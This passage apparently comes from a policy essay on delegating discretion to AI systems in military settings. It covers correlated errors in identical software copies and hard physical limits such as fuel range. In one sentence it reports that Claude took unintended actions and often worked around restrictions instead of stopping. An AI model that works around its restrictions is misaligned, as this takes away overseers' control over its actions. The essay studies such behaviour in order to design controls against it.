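Copies of the same software add a risk that the model leaves out. If 100 units have human commanders who read an order independently, each with a 10 percent chance of misreading it, about 10 units will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 1 in 1,000. If all 100 instead run the same software, with the same 10 percent chance of error, and read the order identically, there is a 10 percent chance that every unit gets it wrong. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but 100 mistaken attacks at once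 could start a war that 10 scattered ones would not. Lawmakers should therefore grant less discretion where harm grows faster than the number of errors. Real copies may differ somewhat, because they receive different information and their answers can vary by chance. Identical software is also easier to fix, since one correction can reach every unit.

Finally, the model assumes that the agent obeys its limits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, and had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Lawmakers who expect such behavior should grant less discretion, or rely on limits that do not depend on how the AI system behaves. For example, a drone that carries only enough fuel to cross the valley cannot attack the next town. Congress can give the system more discretion within such a limit, because the drone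 cannot fly any farther even if the system misreads the mandate.
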